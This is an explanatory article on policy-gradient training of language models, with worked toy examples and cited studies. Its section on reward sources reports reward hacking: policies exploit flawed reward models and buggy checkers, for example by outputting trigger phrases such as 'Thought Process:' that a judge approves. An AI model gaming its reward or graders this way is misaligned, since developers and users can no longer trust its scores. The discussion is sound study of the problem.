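# Policy-gradient update rules for language models, and why the choice of objective matters

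## The models, samples and rewards behind each update

Reinforcement learning methods train a system by scoring its output and adjusting the system so that high-scoring output becomes more likely. Developers of large language models apply them after a model has learned to predict text from a huge collection of documents, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, which is further prediction training on example answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used reinforcement learning to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions far more reliably. DeepSeek used it on mathematics and code. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that one model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 high-school mathematics competition during training.

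The usual policy-gradient algorithms for language models include REINFORCE, PPO, GRPO, GSPO and CISPO. They all update the model's parameters (the billions of adjustable numbers inside it) by repeatedly adding a small multiple of an estimated gradient, the direction of change that raises a chosen quantity fastest. That quantity is the objective, and its negative is the loss. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes that the algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate a response's advantage, meaning how much better it did than average, and in how they limit each update.

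### A language model as a policy

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of these, as Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, write it:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

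If a response has three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its probability is their product, 0.36. The product shrinks very fast as responses get longer. For a thousand tokens at 0.9 each, it is around 10⁻⁴⁶, so programs work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum (about −105 in this case). Small changes also compound. If each of those thousand probabilities rises by one per cent, from 0.9 to 0.909, the whole response becomes about 21,000 times more likely.

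In reinforcement learning, a policy assigns a probability to each available action in each situation, and a language model already does this. In *Lecture 3*, Lambert treats the prompt plus the tokens generated so far as the situation, and the next token as the action. One can equally treat the complete response as a single action, as *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) does by defining the policy as a map from a prompt to a distribution over complete responses.

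The second view allows a toy example that we can work out by hand. Suppose the model can give only three responses to a prompt, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Only B is correct, so it earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. The expected reward is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.3, and training should move probability towards B. A real model has too many possible responses to list them all with their rewards, so the algorithm has to learn from samples.

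### One pass round the loop

Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe training as a repeated cycle of generating, evaluating and updating. In a little more detail, one iteration runs like this:

1. The program draws a batch of prompts from a collection.
2. The model generates several responses to each prompt, picking every token at random according to its own probabilities. Practitioners call this stage the rollout.
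3. A reward function gives each response a number.
4. The program computes the log-probability of every sampled token under the model in training and, where the algorithm needs them, under other copies of the model.
5. The program converts rewards into advantages, computes the gradient of the objective and changes the parameters. The changed model then generates the next batch.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 updates, each using 512 responses (16 to each of 32 questions). Responses could be up to 32,768 tokens long at first, and up to 65,536 late in the run.

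GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek used, samples several responses per prompt because it computes each response's advantage by comparing its reward with the average for that prompt (it also divides by the spread of the rewards). Suppose four samples in the toy example are A, A, B, A. The average reward is 0.25, so B scored 0.75 above average and each A scored 0.25 below. But about 24% of the time, four samples contain no B. Then every reward and every advantage is 0, so the group contributes nothing to the update, even though the program has done all the computation needed to generate it. Gholipour and colleagues call such groups degenerate. With sixteen samples, the chance of missing B falls to 0.3%, but if B's initial probability were only 0.01, it would still be 85%.

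Generation also takes up much of the time in each training step. Gholipour and colleagues cite measurements of roughly 70% to over 90%, and found 49% to 58% in their own smaller test. Trainers therefore try to get more than one update from each rollout. DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at a time, split them at random into 16 smaller batches, and made one update with each. By the sixteenth update, the model had already changed fifteen times since it generated the responses.

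### Current, old and reference policy

Because of that lag, any discussion of these algorithms has to distinguish between several versions of the same model. *Two is better than one* (2026) uses the standard notation for them.

The current policy, π_θ, is the model whose parameters the program is changing right now. It is the one that developers will eventually keep.

The old policy, π_θold, is the model as it was when it generated the current batch of responses. The samples reflect its probabilities rather than the current policy's, so the algorithm corrects for the difference with the probability ratio, which is the current policy's probability of a sampled token or response divided by the old policy's. PPO and GRPO also clip this ratio, which removes a sample's gradient once the policy has moved too far in the direction indicated by the advantage. A program can store the log-probabilities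 at generation time, so it does not need to keep a second model in memory.

The reference policy, π_ref, is a fixed copy of the model. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes it as normally a snapshot from after supervised fine-tuning and before any reinforcement learning. Many algorithms anchor the current policy to π_ref by subtracting from the objective a KL penalty that grows as the two policies diverge.

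Suppose that partway through training, the toy policy assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 to A, B and C. The old policy, from the start of this batch, assigned 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The reference still assigns the original 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. For response B, the current policy's ratio to the old policy is 0.5/0.45, or 1.11, while its ratio to the reference is 0.5/0.3, or 1.67. A policy can stay close to the old policy at every step and still end up far from the reference.

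Lambert warns students against mixing up the two earlier copies, and separates them by saying that the old policy changes with every batch or every few steps while the reference never changes. That is the textbook arrangement, but practice is looser. DeepSeek replaced its reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the anchor moved too. (The same lecture names DeepSeek R1 as a system that dropped the reference model altogether, which does not match DeepSeek's own paper: it gives a KL coefficient of 0.001.)

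### Where the reward comes from

Everything so far takes the reward as given. It comes from one of three kinds of source, and all of them make mistakes.

The oldest of the three in this field is a reward model trained on preferences. For InstructGPT, a team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and each ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI then trained a second language model to output a single number r for a prompt and response, minimising

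loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(other))

averaged over the comparisons. Here σ is the logistic function, which turns a gap between two scores into a probability: a gap of 1 means that the model predicts a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 3 means 95%.

A reward model of this type estimates people's preferences from a limited sample of them. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside the training group 69.6% of the time. Some of the remaining 30% reflects disagreement between people, since the training labelers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. Systematic mistakes, where the reward model consistently overrates some feature of a response, are more worrying. For this reason, DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for its reasoning tasks, having seen policies exploit them in large-scale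 training.

For those tasks, DeepSeek instead used rules that check the answer. In mathematics, the program extracts the final answer and compares it with a known one. For code, it runs the submission against test cases. Lambert is right that rewards of this kind give a policy less to exploit, but treating them as ground truth, as Lambert does, overstates their accuracy. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of automatic checkers and found many errors. Rules that match answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, for example when "0.5" is written as "1/2". In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. Unit tests tend instead to pass programs that are wrong. One mathematics checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) shows in controlled settings that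 search and simple reinforcement learning can exploit bugs like these to earn high reward with low correctness.

For tasks with no checkable answer, or with answers too varied for string matching, developers can use another language model as a judge, often giving it a reference answer or a list of criteria. Judges can accept answers in different formats, but they are easier to fool than string matching. Gupta and Joshi report that on one set of 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives (correct answers rejected) and no false positives (wrong answers accepted), while a model judge produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. Some judges will approve a response that consists of a single colon. When researchers trained a policy against a judge that tended to approve the opening phrases of reasoning, 94% of the policy's outputs turned into the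 words "Thought Process:".

A reward source's error rate matters less than whether the policy can learn to trigger the errors. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers randomly flipped the reward on 40% of mathematics questions, and the model still scored 72.0%, against 75.9% with clean rewards. A different model, however, collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were flipped. In another experiment they review, on arithmetic tasks, a checker wrongly rewarded any response containing the word "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean checker. An error with a trigger rewards the policy for producing the trigger, while random errors push it in no consistent direction.

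### Measuring distance and spread

Three quantities describe how far a policy has moved and how varied its outputs still are. All three are easy to compute for the toy example.

The total variation between two distributions is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities and lies between 0 and 1. For example, turning (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) into (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) moves 0.1 from the first outcome to the second, so the total variation is 0.1.

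KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average log-ratio between two distributions, with the average taken under the first:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) × log(P(y) / Q(y))

For the same change, the KL divergence with the new policy first is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.6) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.3) + 0, or about 0.024 in natural logarithms. It is zero only when the distributions are equal, and it has no upper limit. Swapping the two distributions generally changes the result. A real model has too many possible responses to sum over, so programs estimate the divergence by averaging the difference in log-probabilities over sampled tokens. A single sample can give a negative number (here a sampled A gives −0.18), although the true divergence is never negative.

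Entropy, −Σ P(y) × log P(y), measures how spread out one distribution is. The starting policy has an entropy of about 0.898. The maximum for three responses is 1.099, when all three are equally likely, and a policy that always answers B has an entropy of 0.

The table compares two changes to the starting policy that move almost the same amount of probability.

| Policy (A, B, C) | Total variation from start | KL(new ‖ start) | KL(start ‖ new) | Entropy |
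|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.898 |
| A loses 0.1 to B: 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.024 | 0.023 | 0.943 |
| C loses nearly everything to B: 0.6, 0.399, 0.001 | 0.099 | 0.109 | 0.375 | 0.680 |

Total variation is nearly the same in the two cases, but KL divergence differs, particularly with the starting policy as the first argument, because C has become a hundred times rarer and its log-ratio is therefore large. Entropy rises in one case and falls in the other. Whether a new policy is close to the old one therefore depends on the measure, and a method that limits one of these quantities may not limit the others tightly.

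### Two ways for a run to fail

Zheng and colleagues define training as stable when the model's internal state changes smoothly and both training reward and benchmark scores rise. This is a sensible goal, but it doesn't distinguish between two failures with different causes: training can break down, or it can proceed smoothly towards the wrong thing.

Instability, in the narrower sense, is a failure of the optimisation. In its extreme form it is called collapse, a sudden or lasting loss of reward or of coherent output. In the toy example, even with a perfectly accurate reward, one oversized update could move the policy's probabilities to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, which would reduce expected reward from 0.3 to 0.01. Recovery would then be slow, because a group of sixteen samples would contain at least one B only about 15% of the time.

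Over-optimisation requires a difference between the proxy reward, the score that training maximises, and the true reward, the quality that the score is meant to measure. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as a regime in which raising the proxy lowers the true reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treats the reward-model version as a special case of reward hacking, which covers any exploitation of a flawed score. If a faulty judge replaces the accurate reward in the toy example, giving B a score of 1 and C, wrongly, a score of 2, training might take the policy from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) through (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) to (0.05, 0.15, 0.8). The judge's average score rises from 0.5 to 1.0 to 1.75, while the true reward rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and then falls to 0.15. None of these changes needs to be abrupt, and the run can be stable throughout.

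DeepSeek reports that when it trained against its learned reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. The team calls this reward hacking, and it limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in that stage. Contest programming is a loose stand-in for helpfulness, so part of the fall may be a trade-off between skills.

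A falling reward curve reveals an unstable run, but over-optimisation does not show up on the curve and can only be found by measuring quality separately. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) sampled 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade the answers. The training reward diverged from GPT-4o's score with a fine-tuned model verifier, but not with the rule-based verifier. GPT-4o is also a judge, so its grades can be wrong too.

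## The basic update: old parameters plus a learning rate times a gradient

All of these algorithms change the model with the same rule:

θ ← θ + η × ∇J(θ)

Here θ stands for all the model's parameters, J(θ) for the average reward of a model with those parameters, and η for the learning rate, a positive number. The gradient ∇J(θ) has one entry per parameter, which is the rate at which J changes as that parameter increases. Minimising the loss −J by gradient descent gives the same update, because the two minus signs cancel.

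The "old" parameters in this rule are the ones from just before the update. They are the same as the parameters of the "old policy", which generated the batch, only for the first update after a rollout. The derivation below assumes this first update, when the samples come from the current policy.

### The exact gradient for three responses

Give the toy model from the previous section three parameters, one score (or logit) z for each of the responses A, B and C. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

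π(k) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_A) + exp(z_B) + exp(z_C))

Logits of log 0.6, log 0.3 and log 0.1 give the starting probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Only B earns a reward, so J is simply π(B), or 0.3. Differentiating the softmax gives a slope of π(B) × (1 − π(B)) for B's own logit and −π(B) × π(k) for each of the others:

- A: −0.3 × 0.6 = −0.18
- B: 0.3 × 0.7 = +0.21
- C: −0.3 × 0.1 = −0.03

For any rewards, the gradient's entry for response k is π(k) × (R(k) − J), its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. A and C are equally wrong, but A's logit falls six times as far because A is six times as likely. Multiplying by the probability also slows learning from rare successes. If B had started at 1%, its entry would be only about 0.01.

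| Learning rate | Change in logits (A, B, C) | New probabilities | Expected reward | Straight-line prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.18, +0.21, −0.03 | 0.518, 0.382, 0.100 | 0.382 | 0.377 |
| 10 | −1.8, +2.1, −0.3 | 0.038, 0.934, 0.028 | 0.934 | 1.074 |

The last column predicts the reward by extending the slope at the starting point in a straight line. The prediction is nearly right with a learning rate of 1, but with a learning rate of 10 it exceeds 1, the highest possible reward, so the gradient no longer describes the update's effect. The large step happens to work well here because the gradient is exact and the reward is correct.

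### From a sum over responses to an average over samples

That calculation went through every possible response. To learn from samples instead, the algorithm needs the gradient in the form of an average over responses that the policy itself generates. For one prompt x, start from the definition of expected reward:

J(θ) = Σ π_θ(y | x) × R(y)

The sum runs over all responses y. The reward of a given response does not depend on θ, so only the probabilities contribute to the gradient:

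∇J(θ) = Σ R(y) × ∇π_θ(y | x)

The program can't estimate this by sampling yet, since the terms carry no probabilities as weights. The log-derivative identity puts them back. The derivative of a logarithm is ∇log π = ∇π / π, so ∇π = π × ∇log π, and therefore

∇J(θ) = Σ π_θ(y | x) × R(y) × ∇log π_θ(y | x) = E[R(y) × ∇log π_θ(y | x)]

where E denotes the average over responses drawn from the policy. Now the program can generate a response, score it, multiply the score by the gradient of the response's log-probability, and average the results. Averaging over prompts as well gives the gradient for the whole training set.

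This formula uses the reward's value but not its derivative, so the reward can come from a reward model, a unit test or a human rater.

Since a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, the gradient becomes

∇J(θ) = E[Σ_t R(y) × ∇log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)]

where y_t is the token at position t and y_<t are the tokens before it. Each term ∇log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) is the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled token more likely in that context. In reinforcement learning generally, the probability of an episode also includes the probabilities of whatever the environment does between actions. Lambert shows that these drop out because they don't depend on θ. With ordinary text generation there is hardly anything to drop, as the only thing that happens after a token is that the program appends it to the text.

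Treating the response as one action gives the same gradient as treating each token as a separate action, as long as the whole response shares one reward. The gradients differ once tokens receive different weights.

### What a single sample gives

In the toy example, the gradient of a sampled response's log-probability has a simple form: 1 minus its own probability for its own logit, and minus the other responses' probabilities for theirs. If the model samples B, the estimate is

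1 × (−0.6, 0.7, −0.1)

which points in exactly the right direction but is 3.3 times too long. With a learning rate of 1, that update raises B's probability to 0.59, where the exact gradient would have raised it to 0.38. If the model samples A or C, the reward is 0 and so is the estimate, and nothing changes. That happens 70% of the time. The average, 0.3 × (−0.6, 0.7, −0.1), is the exact gradient (−0.18, 0.21, −0.03).

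The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, but noisy. Its variance, the average squared distance from the exact gradient, is 0.181, more than twice the exact gradient's squared length (0.077). Averaging over N independent samples divides the variance by N, but each sample from a language model may be thousands of tokens long, so reducing noise this way takes a lot of compute.

### Williams's three factors

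The method is much older than language models. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, studied neural networks whose units fire at random and changed each parameter by

α × (r − b) × e

and named any algorithm of this form REINFORCE, for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor x Offset Reinforcement x Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor α is the learning rate. The offset reinforcement is the reward r minus a baseline b. The characteristic eligibility e is the derivative of the log-probability of the sampled output with respect to the parameter, so it measures how much that parameter contributed to producing this particular output.

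Williams proved that if all parameters share the same learning rate α, the average update equals α times the gradient of expected reward. If the learning rates differ between parameters, the average update may point in a different direction from the gradient, but never in one that decreases expected reward.

Two extensions in the same paper fit a language model almost exactly. The first adds up the eligibilities of the steps in an episode that has many random steps and one reward at the end, which gives the sum over tokens above. The second uses ordinary backpropagation to compute the eligibility of every parameter in a network where only the output is random. A language model is such a network because its only random step is choosing the next token.

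Williams acknowledged that there was no general proof that the algorithm converges. In a simple case with two actions, the average update always favours the better action, but the learner can still settle permanently on the worse one. Learning was also slow when the reward came only at the end, because the method spreads credit evenly over all the steps. Language models have the same problem on a larger scale. In a correct solution of 5,000 tokens, wrong turns that the model later corrected get as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

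### Subtracting a baseline

The formula with R(y) alone has no b in it. Subtracting one is legitimate because the extra term averages to zero:

E[b × ∇log π_θ(y | x)] = b × Σ π_θ(y | x) × ∇π_θ(y | x) / π_θ(y | x) = b × ∇Σ π_θ(y | x) = b × ∇1 = 0

The probabilities sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The baseline b may depend on the prompt, but the proof requires that it not depend on the sampled response, because only then can we move b outside the sum.

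The same argument works at each token position if we treat the text so far as the prompt, so the baseline for token t can depend on the prompt and every earlier token. Rewards collected before token t are already fixed, so they also act as a baseline. The algorithm can therefore leave them out and weight each token only by the reward that follows it. This matters when the reward includes a part for every token, such as a KL penalty, but changes nothing when there is a single reward at the end of the response.

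Replacing R(y) with R(y) − b, an estimate of the advantage A_t, gives the form that most papers start from:

∇J(θ) = E[Σ_t A_t × ∇log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)]

The table applies a baseline of 0.3, the expected reward, to the toy example.

| Sampled response | Chance | Gradient of log-probability | Estimate, no baseline | Estimate, baseline 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | (0.4, −0.3, −0.1) | (0, 0, 0) | (−0.12, 0.09, 0.03) |
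| B | 0.3 | (−0.6, 0.7, −0.1) | (−0.6, 0.7, −0.1) | (−0.42, 0.49, −0.07) |
| C | 0.1 | (−0.6, −0.3, 0.9) | (0, 0, 0) | (0.18, 0.09, −0.27) |
| Average | | (0, 0, 0) | (−0.18, 0.21, −0.03) | (−0.18, 0.21, −0.03) |
| Variance | | | 0.181 | 0.074 |

The third column averages to zero, consistent with the proof, so both estimators have the same average. The baseline cuts the variance by 59%. Getting the same reduction without it would take about 2.4 times as many samples. Failures now also change the logits, so sampling A lowers A's logit, whereas before it had no effect.

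A single sample can still be misleading. If the model samples C, the update lowers C's logit and raises the other two, but it raises A's more than B's, and B's probability falls slightly, to 0.29. With a learning rate of 10, the same sample would reduce B's probability to 0.17.

The benefit of a baseline is easiest to see when all the rewards are large. Adding 10 to every reward in the toy example, so that A and C earn 10 and B earns 11, changes neither the best policy nor the exact gradient. But without a baseline, a sampled A now produces an estimate of (4, −3, −1), a strong push towards a wrong answer that other samples must cancel. The variance rises from 0.18 to about 59. Subtracting the average reward leaves only the differences between responses. Williams describes the same problem with rewards that are always positive. Without a baseline, the learner follows a biased random walk and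 may end up at the inferior output, while any baseline between the two possible rewards always moves it towards the better one.

The average reward is a good baseline, though usually not the best. Lambert slightly overstates its merit by listing the advantage, measured against the true expected reward, as the weight with the lowest possible variance. In the toy example, the best constant baseline is 0.478, which gives a variance of 0.057. It is higher than the mean reward of 0.3 because it is an average that gives more weight to responses with longer log-probability gradients, and B's gradient is longer than A's. *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines* (2022) gives conditions under which the expected reward is optimal, and the notes for Stanford's machine-learning course CS229 describe it as near-optimal in general. The difference matters little in practice. Williams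 reports that simulations with a variance-minimising baseline learned only slightly faster, and that this baseline is harder to estimate.

### Baselines from other samples

A trainer does not know the expected reward for a prompt and has to estimate it. The estimate that takes the least compute is a running average of all past rewards, which Williams already used, but this average is the same for every prompt. Suppose a model solves one problem in 90% of its attempts and another in 10%, and the running average is 0.5. A correct answer then gets an advantage of 0.5 on both problems, even though it is routine on the first and rare on the second.

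If the program samples several responses to each prompt, it can use them as baselines for one another. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, used this idea to train a model that proposes routes for the travelling salesman problem. In later slides, Kool and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Distributions by Sampling Without Replacement*, credit the formula to Mnih and Rezende (2016). It now goes by the name of REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, or RLOO. With K responses to a prompt and rewards R₁ to R_K, the advantage of response k is its reward minus the mean of the others:

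A_k = R_k − (1 / (K − 1)) × Σ_{j≠k} R_j

Leaving out R_k keeps the baseline independent of the response it applies to, so the condition in the proof holds and the estimate stays unbiased.

One can also subtract the mean of the whole group, R̄, as GRPO does before it divides by the spread of the rewards. R_k is then part of its own baseline, which breaks the condition. The damage is small and easy to calculate, because the two advantages differ only by a constant factor:

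A_k = (K / (K − 1)) × (R_k − R̄)

The group-mean estimate is therefore (K − 1)/K times the RLOO estimate. On average, it points in the direction of the true gradient but is too short, by 25% for groups of four and about 6% for groups of sixteen. If every group has the same size, multiplying the learning rate by K/(K − 1) fully corrects for this.

For the group A, A, B, A from the previous section, subtracting the group mean gave advantages of 0.75 for B and −0.25 for each A. RLOO gives B an advantage of 1 − 0 = 1 and each A an advantage of 0 − 1/3 = −0.33, which are 4/3 as large as the group-mean advantages. Averaging the four terms gives a gradient estimate of (−0.25, 0.25, 0) with RLOO and about (−0.19, 0.19, 0) with the group mean. The exact gradient is (−0.18, 0.21, −0.03), so the group mean happens to be closer for this group. Both estimates have 0 for C instead of −0.03 because no sample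 was C.

A program can compute these gradients by automatic differentiation of a loss. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) gives the usual recipe for RLOO, in which the program sums the token log-probabilities of each response, multiplies the sum by the response's advantage, averages over all responses and prompts, and negates the result. It treats the advantages as constants when differentiating. For the group above, the loss is 0.173. Only the gradient of this loss is meaningful. Its value does not measure expected reward, and a lower value does not mean a better model, so progress has to be judged from the reward instead of the loss curve used in supervised training.

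### A learned value network

Baselines computed from other samples give every token in a response the same advantage. PPO traditionally tries to improve on this with a value network (or critic), a second model that predicts the final reward from the prompt and the tokens so far. Training minimises the squared difference between these predictions and the rewards that follow. The value network is usually about as large as the policy, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives the network's memory use as a reason to prefer REINFORCE methods.

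Write V_t for the prediction just before token t, and r_t for the reward that arrives with token t, which is zero until the last token if the only reward is for the whole response. The temporal-difference residual

δ_t = r_t + V_{t+1} − V_t

measures how much the prediction improved when the model chose that token. After the last token there is nothing left to predict, so V is 0 there. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) introduced for control tasks, adds up the residuals from token t onwards with shrinking weights:

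A_t = δ_t + λ × δ_{t+1} + λ² × δ_{t+2} + …

The general formula also has a discount factor for later rewards, but Lambert notes that almost everyone sets it to 1 for language models. λ, which ranges from 0 to 1, controls how much the advantage estimate relies on the value network. At λ = 0, the advantage is just the change in prediction at that one token. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the actual reward minus V_t, which is REINFORCE with a learned baseline.

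Suppose a response has three tokens and earns a reward of 1. The value network predicts 0.5 before the first token, 0.4 after it and 0.8 after the second. The residuals are then −0.1, 0.4 and 0.2.

| λ | Advantage of token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

With λ = 0, the first token gets a penalty even though the response succeeded, because the value network's prediction fell when the model chose it. This is the credit assignment that REINFORCE lacks, provided the value network is right. But if the drop from 0.5 to 0.4 was an error, the update pushes the token's probability in the wrong direction, and collecting more samples will not average the error out. A low λ therefore reduces variance but adds bias.

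Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default, but for long responses this has a very different effect from a value of 1. The actual reward enters only through the last residual, and for a token 100 positions before the end, that residual has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. Over most of a long chain of reasoning, this setting therefore relies almost entirely on the value network's predictions.

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) tested whether the bias is worth accepting. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences, with λ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. Reward during training was highest at λ = 1 and fell steadily as λ decreased. In their wider comparison, a plain policy gradient beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win-rate (the share of head-to-head comparisons won), depending on the model and dataset. RLOO also beat PPO for every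 pairing of model and dataset.

Their explanation is that a pretrained model already puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so the gradient has little variance and accepting bias to reduce it further isn't worthwhile. That is plausible, but an inaccurate value network would produce the same results. Lambert points out that nobody has established good practice for training a value network from a language model, so this second explanation is hard to rule out. The experiments also used preference rewards and predate the widespread use of long reasoning traces. They are good evidence against using a low λ with the value networks of 2024, but weaker evidence against value networks in general.

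### One form for all the methods

Every estimator so far has the same shape:

gradient estimate = Σ_t w_t × ∇log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)

averaged over the sampled responses. Only the weight w_t differs.

| Method | Weight on token t |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on the response | 1 |
| REINFORCE without a baseline | R |
| REINFORCE with a running average | R minus the average of past rewards |
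| RLOO | R minus the mean of the other K − 1 rewards |
| Group mean | R minus the mean of all K rewards |
| Value network with GAE | δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + … |

A token becomes more likely if its weight is positive and less likely if it is negative. Supervised fine-tuning belongs in the table because it raises the log-probability of every token in the example with equal weight. Reinforcement learning applies the same operation to text the model wrote itself, with weights that can be negative.

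The weight depends on the objective, even when two objectives both reward only correct answers. The derivation above maximised the success rate J on each prompt. Suppose a developer maximised its logarithm instead. The gradient of log J is ∇J / J, so each weight is divided by the prompt's success rate. In the toy example, the gradient becomes (−0.6, 0.7, −0.1), which points in the same direction but is more than three times as long. Across many prompts, the direction changes too, because the logarithm puts relatively more weight on problems the model rarely solves. The weights become 100 times as large for a problem it solves 1% of the time, but only 1.1 times as large for one it solves 90% of the time.

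Lambert's *Language model reinforcement learning at a glance* lists the losses for PPO, GRPO, GSPO, CISPO and others on one page. These objectives look much less alike than the rows of this table, but their gradients have the same form. For example, PPO's objective contains the probability ratio between the current and old policies, and the gradient of that ratio is the ratio times ∇log π_θ. PPO's weight on ∇log π_θ is therefore the ratio times the advantage, or zero where clipping applies. For the first update after a rollout, every ratio is 1, so the weight is the advantage.

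## What sets the size of a step

The learning rate η is one of several settings that determine how far each update moves the model. Lambert's *Lecture 4* gives 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ as a typical range for PPO. The optimiser, a cap on the gradient's length, the batch size, and the way the program normalises rewards and averages over tokens all scale the quantity that η multiplies. The number of updates per batch then multiplies the total movement. Two runs with the same η can therefore change a model by very different amounts.

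### How Adam rescales the gradient

Most trainers don't add η times the gradient directly. They use an optimiser called Adam, or its variant AdamW, which also pulls every parameter slightly towards zero. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient g and one of g²:

m ← 0.9 × m + 0.1 × g

v ← 0.999 × v + 0.001 × g²

θ ← θ + η × m / (√v + ε)

The first average, m, is the momentum, which smooths the gradient over roughly the last ten steps. Dividing by √v scales each parameter's step by the typical size of its own gradient. The constant ε, often 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. (Adam also corrects for starting both averages at zero, which matters only early on.)

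On Adam's first step, m/√v is +1 or −1 for every parameter, whatever the size of its gradient. In the toy example, a plain gradient step lowers A's logit six times as much as C's. Adam's first step is (−η, +η, −η), which lowers both logits by the same amount.

If a developer multiplies every reward by 10, then g, m and √v all become ten times as large and the factor cancels. Without Adam, the change would have the same effect as multiplying η by 10. However, a KL penalty in the objective does not grow with the rewards, so it becomes ten times weaker relative to them. Changing the scale mid-run also has a temporary effect, because m adapts within tens of steps while v takes about a thousand. The cancellation is also incomplete for parameters with gradients as small as ε.

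Adam's rescaling can also undo an intended effect of the objective. *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) studies an objective that damps the gradient to preserve randomness in the policy. In a toy problem with one continuous action, Adam with a small ε removes much of this damping, so the policy converges and loses its randomness faster.

Adam also keeps changing the parameters when the gradient contains no information. If g is noise with an average of zero, averaging over ten steps shrinks it to about 23% of √v, so each parameter still moves randomly by about 23% of η per step.

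### Plain gradient steps against Adam

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, tested whether reinforcement learning needs Adam's running averages. They trained three models on mathematics with GRPO, using AdamW, stochastic gradient descent (SGD, which keeps no running averages), SGD with momentum, and RMSProp, which divides by √v but has no momentum. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks, with responses limited to about 3,000 or 8,000 tokens.

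| Model and response limit | AdamW | SGD | SGD with momentum | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 3K | 55.6 | 55.8 | 47.1 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, 8K | 69.5 | 70.0 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 3K | 46.0 | 48.6 | 48.9 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 8K | 58.2 | 56.8 | 57.7 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 3K | 29.2 | 29.4 | 27.4 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 8K | 27.6 | 29.6 | 27.9 | 28.4 |

SGD matched AdamW here, which is surprising because SGD usually trains large language models poorly on text. SGD also used 15.7 GB less memory on the 1.7-billion-parameter model and beat AdamW by more than 8 points in first-attempt accuracy on programming tasks. But in a longer, 500-step run, AdamW was ahead by 0.6 to 1.5 points.

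The claim that SGD is often better has weaker support. Two of the six benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so one more correct answer on either moves the average by more than half a point. SGD's learning rate came from a sweep on Qwen3-8B, while AdamW ran at 10⁻⁶ throughout. RMSProp beat AdamW in all six rows, so the table is better evidence against momentum than against dividing by √v.

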